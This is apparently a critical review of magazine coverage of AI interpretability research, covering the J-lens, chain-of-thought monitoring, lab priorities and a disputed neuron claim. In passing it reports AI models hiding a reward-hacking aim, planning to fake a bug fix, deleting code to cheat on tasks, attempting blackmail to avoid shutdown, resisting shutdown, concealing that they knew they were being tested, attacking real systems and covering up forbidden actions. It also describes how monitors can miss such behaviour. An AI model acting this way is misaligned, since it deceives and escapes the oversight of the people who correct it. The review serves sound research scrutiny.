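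Heaven reports the case accurately and quotes Claude's working notes, where Claude wrote that it could "pretend" to have found the bug. The quotation shows that the J-lens was not essential here, because anyone reading the notes would have caught the plan a sentence or so later.

The lens is more valuable when the text contains no such admission. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim. Even on a question such as 17 times 23, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words in the J-lens. The J-lens showed neither word for a version of the model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens did not show either word.

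In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the scenario, and Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed words linked to recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was staged, though it still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

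Heaven writes that what a model is doing can "often" differ from what it says it is doing. These cases show that this can happen, but they can't establish how often because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

### How the July 2026 article describes Claude

Heaven writes that if "Claude were a person (which it is not)", the words in the J-space might reveal what was on its mind. He repeats the caveat later in the article. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, is less careful. It describes an active pattern as a word Claude has "on its mind" and the J-lens as a way to see what Claude is thinking.

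Heaven is too cautious in one place, calling the appearance of "panic" and "fake" a very sophisticated form of "word association". That might be fair if the words only accompanied the model's reasoning, but the spider experiment showed that changing such words can change the answer. Describing that experiment would have given readers a better idea of why the researchers take the J-space seriously.

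The comparison with human consciousness comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they share. Heaven writes that it is far from clear how seriously to take the comparison, "even to Anthropic". This summary merges two questions. It is right about feelings and experience, which Anthropic says its experiments do not demonstrate. But the company is more confident about access consciousness, meaning that information is available for report, reasoning and control, and believes its results have something substantial to add there.

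Still, his restraint compares well with other coverage. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) has a headline that makes Claude sound more human, although it also notes that the paper uses "conscious" more than 200 times without declaring Claude conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

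Some of the article's details are less reliable. Heaven describes the J-space as a "hidden area" inside Claude Opus 4.6, but it is a set of patterns in the same neurons the model uses for everything else. The mistake is understandable, since Axios reports that Anthropic's own video also described a separate area. Gurnee and colleagues did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used Opus 4.6 only for some, including the case of the invented bug.

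An online copy of the article gets the arithmetic example wrong. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The copy has 4 + 7 instead of 4 + 17, so 21 looks like Claude's mistake. The copy has also lost the multiplication signs, which suggests the error may have been made in copying and not at the magazine.

### Tom McGrath's warning

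The only outside expert Heaven quotes is Tom McGrath, chief scientist and cofounder of Goodfire. Heaven says what Goodfire does, so readers can see that McGrath has a commercial interest in the field. But the article doesn't mention that Gurnee and colleagues thank him for feedback on earlier versions of their paper. McGrath knew the work well, but he was not a fully independent judge of it.

Other commentators were available, because Anthropic had invited several to respond. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains their replies. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired the research, call the finding a "landmark in consciousness research". They also list important differences between Claude and people, including Claude's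 lack of a body and of a lasting memory of events. Both have a stake in the theory and had discussed drafts with Anthropic. Neel Nanda works for a competitor, Google DeepMind, but he provided better evidence than an opinion by reproducing some of the findings on an open model.

The article's most useful caveat comes from McGrath, who welcomes the J-lens as an extra tool but warns that a thought missing from it may still be present in the model. "For auditing, you probably want more of a guarantee," he told Heaven. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the lens alone is not enough to monitor a model. Each entry is a single token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. Practised behaviour can also bypass the J-space. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them in roughly the right places, which requires keeping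 track of their length. But numbers appeared in the J-lens only when the researchers asked a question that depended on the count. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour enough might carry it out without any sign in the lens.

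## Judging a whole field: the breakthrough list and a disputed claim

On 12 January 2026, the magazine moved beyond single studies and named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies of the year (MIT Technology Review, 2026). The annual list, then in its 25th year, also includes sodium-ion batteries and the genetic scoring of embryos. In the print issue, the editors call their choices educated guesses about which advances will "drive progress or incite the most change" in the years ahead, for better or worse (MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies*, 2026). They can therefore list a technology because they expect it to matter, without proof that the research has reached its goals.

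Heaven wrote the entry and based it mainly on Anthropic's work. In 2024 the company found features in Claude, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and in 2025 it traced the paths from prompt to response. Heaven adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar techniques to try to explain unexpected behaviour, such as when models appear to deceive people.

The entry also covers chain-of-thought monitoring, a quite different technique that relies on a reasoning model's working notes, known as its chain of thought. At OpenAI, a second language model reads these notes during training and testing and flags any admission of bad behaviour. In a companion feature, Heaven describes how a leading reasoning model, when researchers asked it to fix a bug, sometimes just deleted the faulty code. A reviewer could easily miss the deletion among many thousands of lines, but the model had written down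 what it was going to do. Bowen Baker's team at OpenAI showed these cases to the colleagues training the model, who changed the setup to make cheating harder.

The monitor reads the text that the model writes and does not examine the parts that produced it, so strictly speaking this is not mechanistic interpretability. Heaven introduces it as "another new approach", but he puts it under the heading "Mechanistic interpretability". Because it supplies the most practical result in the entry, someone skimming could credit that result to mechanistic interpretability.

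He ends by warning that researchers disagree about how far these techniques can go, and that some think language models are too complicated for anyone ever to understand fully. This is a fair warning for such a short text.

### Models as organisms

The companion feature, called "The new biologists" in print, explains why researchers study something people made as if they had found it in the wild. Josh Batson of Anthropic told Heaven that models are grown or evolved, not built, and that studying them is "very much a biological type of analysis". The comparison is apt because researchers have to find a model's internal parts, guess what they do and test the guess by interfering with them, much as a biologist disables a gene. It also prepares readers for separate findings about particular behaviours, with no general theory behind them.

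The feature's best example is about emergent misalignment. Dan Mossing and colleagues at OpenAI compared the insides of models with and without the bad training, and found ten parts that seemed to represent toxic or sarcastic characters from the internet. One was associated with hate speech and dysfunctional relationships, another with sarcastic advice, and a third with snarky reviews. Training a model on one narrow fault, such as bad legal advice, also strengthened these parts, which helps explain why it behaved badly in conversations unrelated to law.

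Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind investigated a claim that the company's Gemini model had stopped people from turning it off in a simulated task. The team found that Gemini was confused about which instruction mattered more. Once they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, Gemini complied.

The comparison with organisms fits Anthropic's banana study less well. The company found that one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the judgement that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If the two don't match, Claude can contradict itself. Batson likens this to a book in which pizza is the best food on page five and pasta is the best on page 17, and it is pointless to ask what the book really thinks. People tend to expect more coherence from a living creature, and a developer who expected the same of a model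 could wrongly assume that it would behave consistently across similar situations.

The comparison to biology also understates the access researchers have. A biologist can't record every cell in a living animal or make it repeat a moment exactly. People who have a model's parameters can record every activation, repeat a calculation exactly, and change one number without changing the rest. Heaven also writes that most parameters come from a learning algorithm that is "itself too complicated to follow". The algorithm's basic procedure is simple, and only the result of repeating it an enormous number of times is too complicated to follow.

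Heaven makes a more technical mistake when he describes a sparse autoencoder as a second model that responds to any prompt more or less as the original does. A sparse autoencoder can't respond to prompts, and his description is a much better fit for the substitute model used in circuit tracing.

The mistake also affects Heaven's account of Nanda's criticism that Anthropic is learning only about "clone models" and not the ones people use. The criticism has some merit, but Anthropic also tests its explanations on Claude itself, as in Heaven's own Golden Gate Bridge example.

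The comparison is least helpful when it describes models as "xenomorphs that have appeared in our midst", because models learn from human writing and companies choose to build them. In a September 2026 opinion piece for the magazine, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. The same objection can be made to describing a product as an alien arrival.

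### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025, when the magazine's issue was almost ready to print (the pages of Heaven's feature carry a production date of 3 December). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team explains that over the previous year it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. It now judges its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. It also advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and to design new ones only when those have failed.

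In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. Simple activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, worked better in that study than complex methods. According to Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

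Readers of Heaven's feature learned much of this from Nanda, who told Heaven that excitement about fully explaining models had ebbed and added, "I don't think it has gone super well." He was still upbeat, because researchers can do many useful things without understanding every detail. The feature therefore described DeepMind's position well, even though the team's post came out too late to shape the printed text.

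Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers needed to find out why.

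Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting a model's activations directly have become more urgent. DeepMind's advice to try reading the chain of thought first may still be sensible, but a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong is less reassuring now than it was in 2025.

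Heaven had warned in the feature that the notes might not stay useful, though he emphasised a different cause. Training pushes reasoning models to write more efficiently, which could eventually make their notes unreadable to people. The model that cheated on its coding tasks was already writing fragments such as "Many details. Hard." Shorter notes still contain some of the reasoning, whereas Lindsey worries that more of it may never reach the notes. Chain-of-thought monitoring had the best practical record of anything in the breakthrough entry, but within a year its future also looked the most doubtful.

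Methods for looking inside models have meanwhile found practical uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a readable description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. During Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which Claude thought it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Mossing, who had worked on the toxic personas at OpenAI, is a co-author.

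None of this undercuts the listing, because Anthropic now relies on interpretability to investigate real incidents and check models before release, which is the kind of importance the magazine predicted. A more ambitious reading of the listing has held up less well. Heaven wrote in the entry that mechanistic interpretability aims to map features and the pathways between them "across an entire model", but by the end of 2026, two of the field's leading teams had prioritized more immediate problems.

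### Does each neuron have one job?

Cammarata's essay, the subject of the October 2026 article, is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. At OpenAI, Cammarata had helped pioneer techniques for probing individual neurons. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

The older view starts from a shortage of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a network with 1,000 of them. If each neuron represents one concept, the network can represent 1,000 concepts at most. Suppose instead that each concept corresponds to a pair of active neurons. There are then

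1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

possible pairs. The network has room for far more concepts, but each neuron belongs to 999 pairs, so its activity alone doesn't reveal which concept is present. Real networks need not use pairs, but superposition involves the same trade-off. It works best when few concepts are active at once, because several active pairs could be confused with one another.

In Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, the neuron that responded to cat faces and car fronts looked like evidence for this. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now argues the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, it detects one feature, and it seemed to detect two because researchers sorted the images by object instead of by shape.

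The essay also revisits a result Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which the signal for a car seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak research tools. After changes to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons alone therefore can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, where a larger version had a neuron for each kind.

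Cammarata and colleagues count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call each side a pole. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, they estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

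The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one idea that grew by sensible steps, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. The result also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker responses the judge includes. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and says the essay gives a single figure partly because early readers felt lost without one. The figure is best read as a rough way of saying that most neurons are less arbitrary than researchers believed.

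### The objections

*Media Monitor* summarises the views of three sceptics included in the magazine's article. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and estimates that people can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly.

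Potts is a little harsh, since the redesigned image model is an experiment that others can examine. But the essay calls its argument a "working hypothesis", which is close to a hunch with some evidence behind it.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A researcher may be able to say what activates nearly every neuron and still have no idea how thousands of them together produce a legal argument or a decision to cheat. Cammarata allowed for this, telling the magazine that some people have taken the claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. That question is central to the dispute, because readable neurons would be of limited use if the important information lay in their combinations.

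Anthropic researchers have since provided some support for Cammarata's claim, reporting in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than the claim, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. But it makes single neurons look more worthwhile to study, and it comes from a company that had invested heavily in the alternative. Still, Lindsey's account of Anthropic's more practical priorities came out after both the essay and this study.

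The headline, "'We were looking at it wrong': The explosive claim that's upended the AI world", seems much stronger than the article. The claim did cause a stir. The magazine reported that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. But "upended" implies that the field has changed its mind, which Nanda's comment contradicts. Cammarata and colleagues had also not yet published their technical results on modern language models.

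Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, has a commercial interest in the answer because its tools are easier to promote if networks are readable. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In July the magazine relied on Goodfire's McGrath alone for outside comment on the J-lens. In October it quoted three critics from outside Goodfire, which gave readers a much better basis for judging a claim that could benefit the startup.
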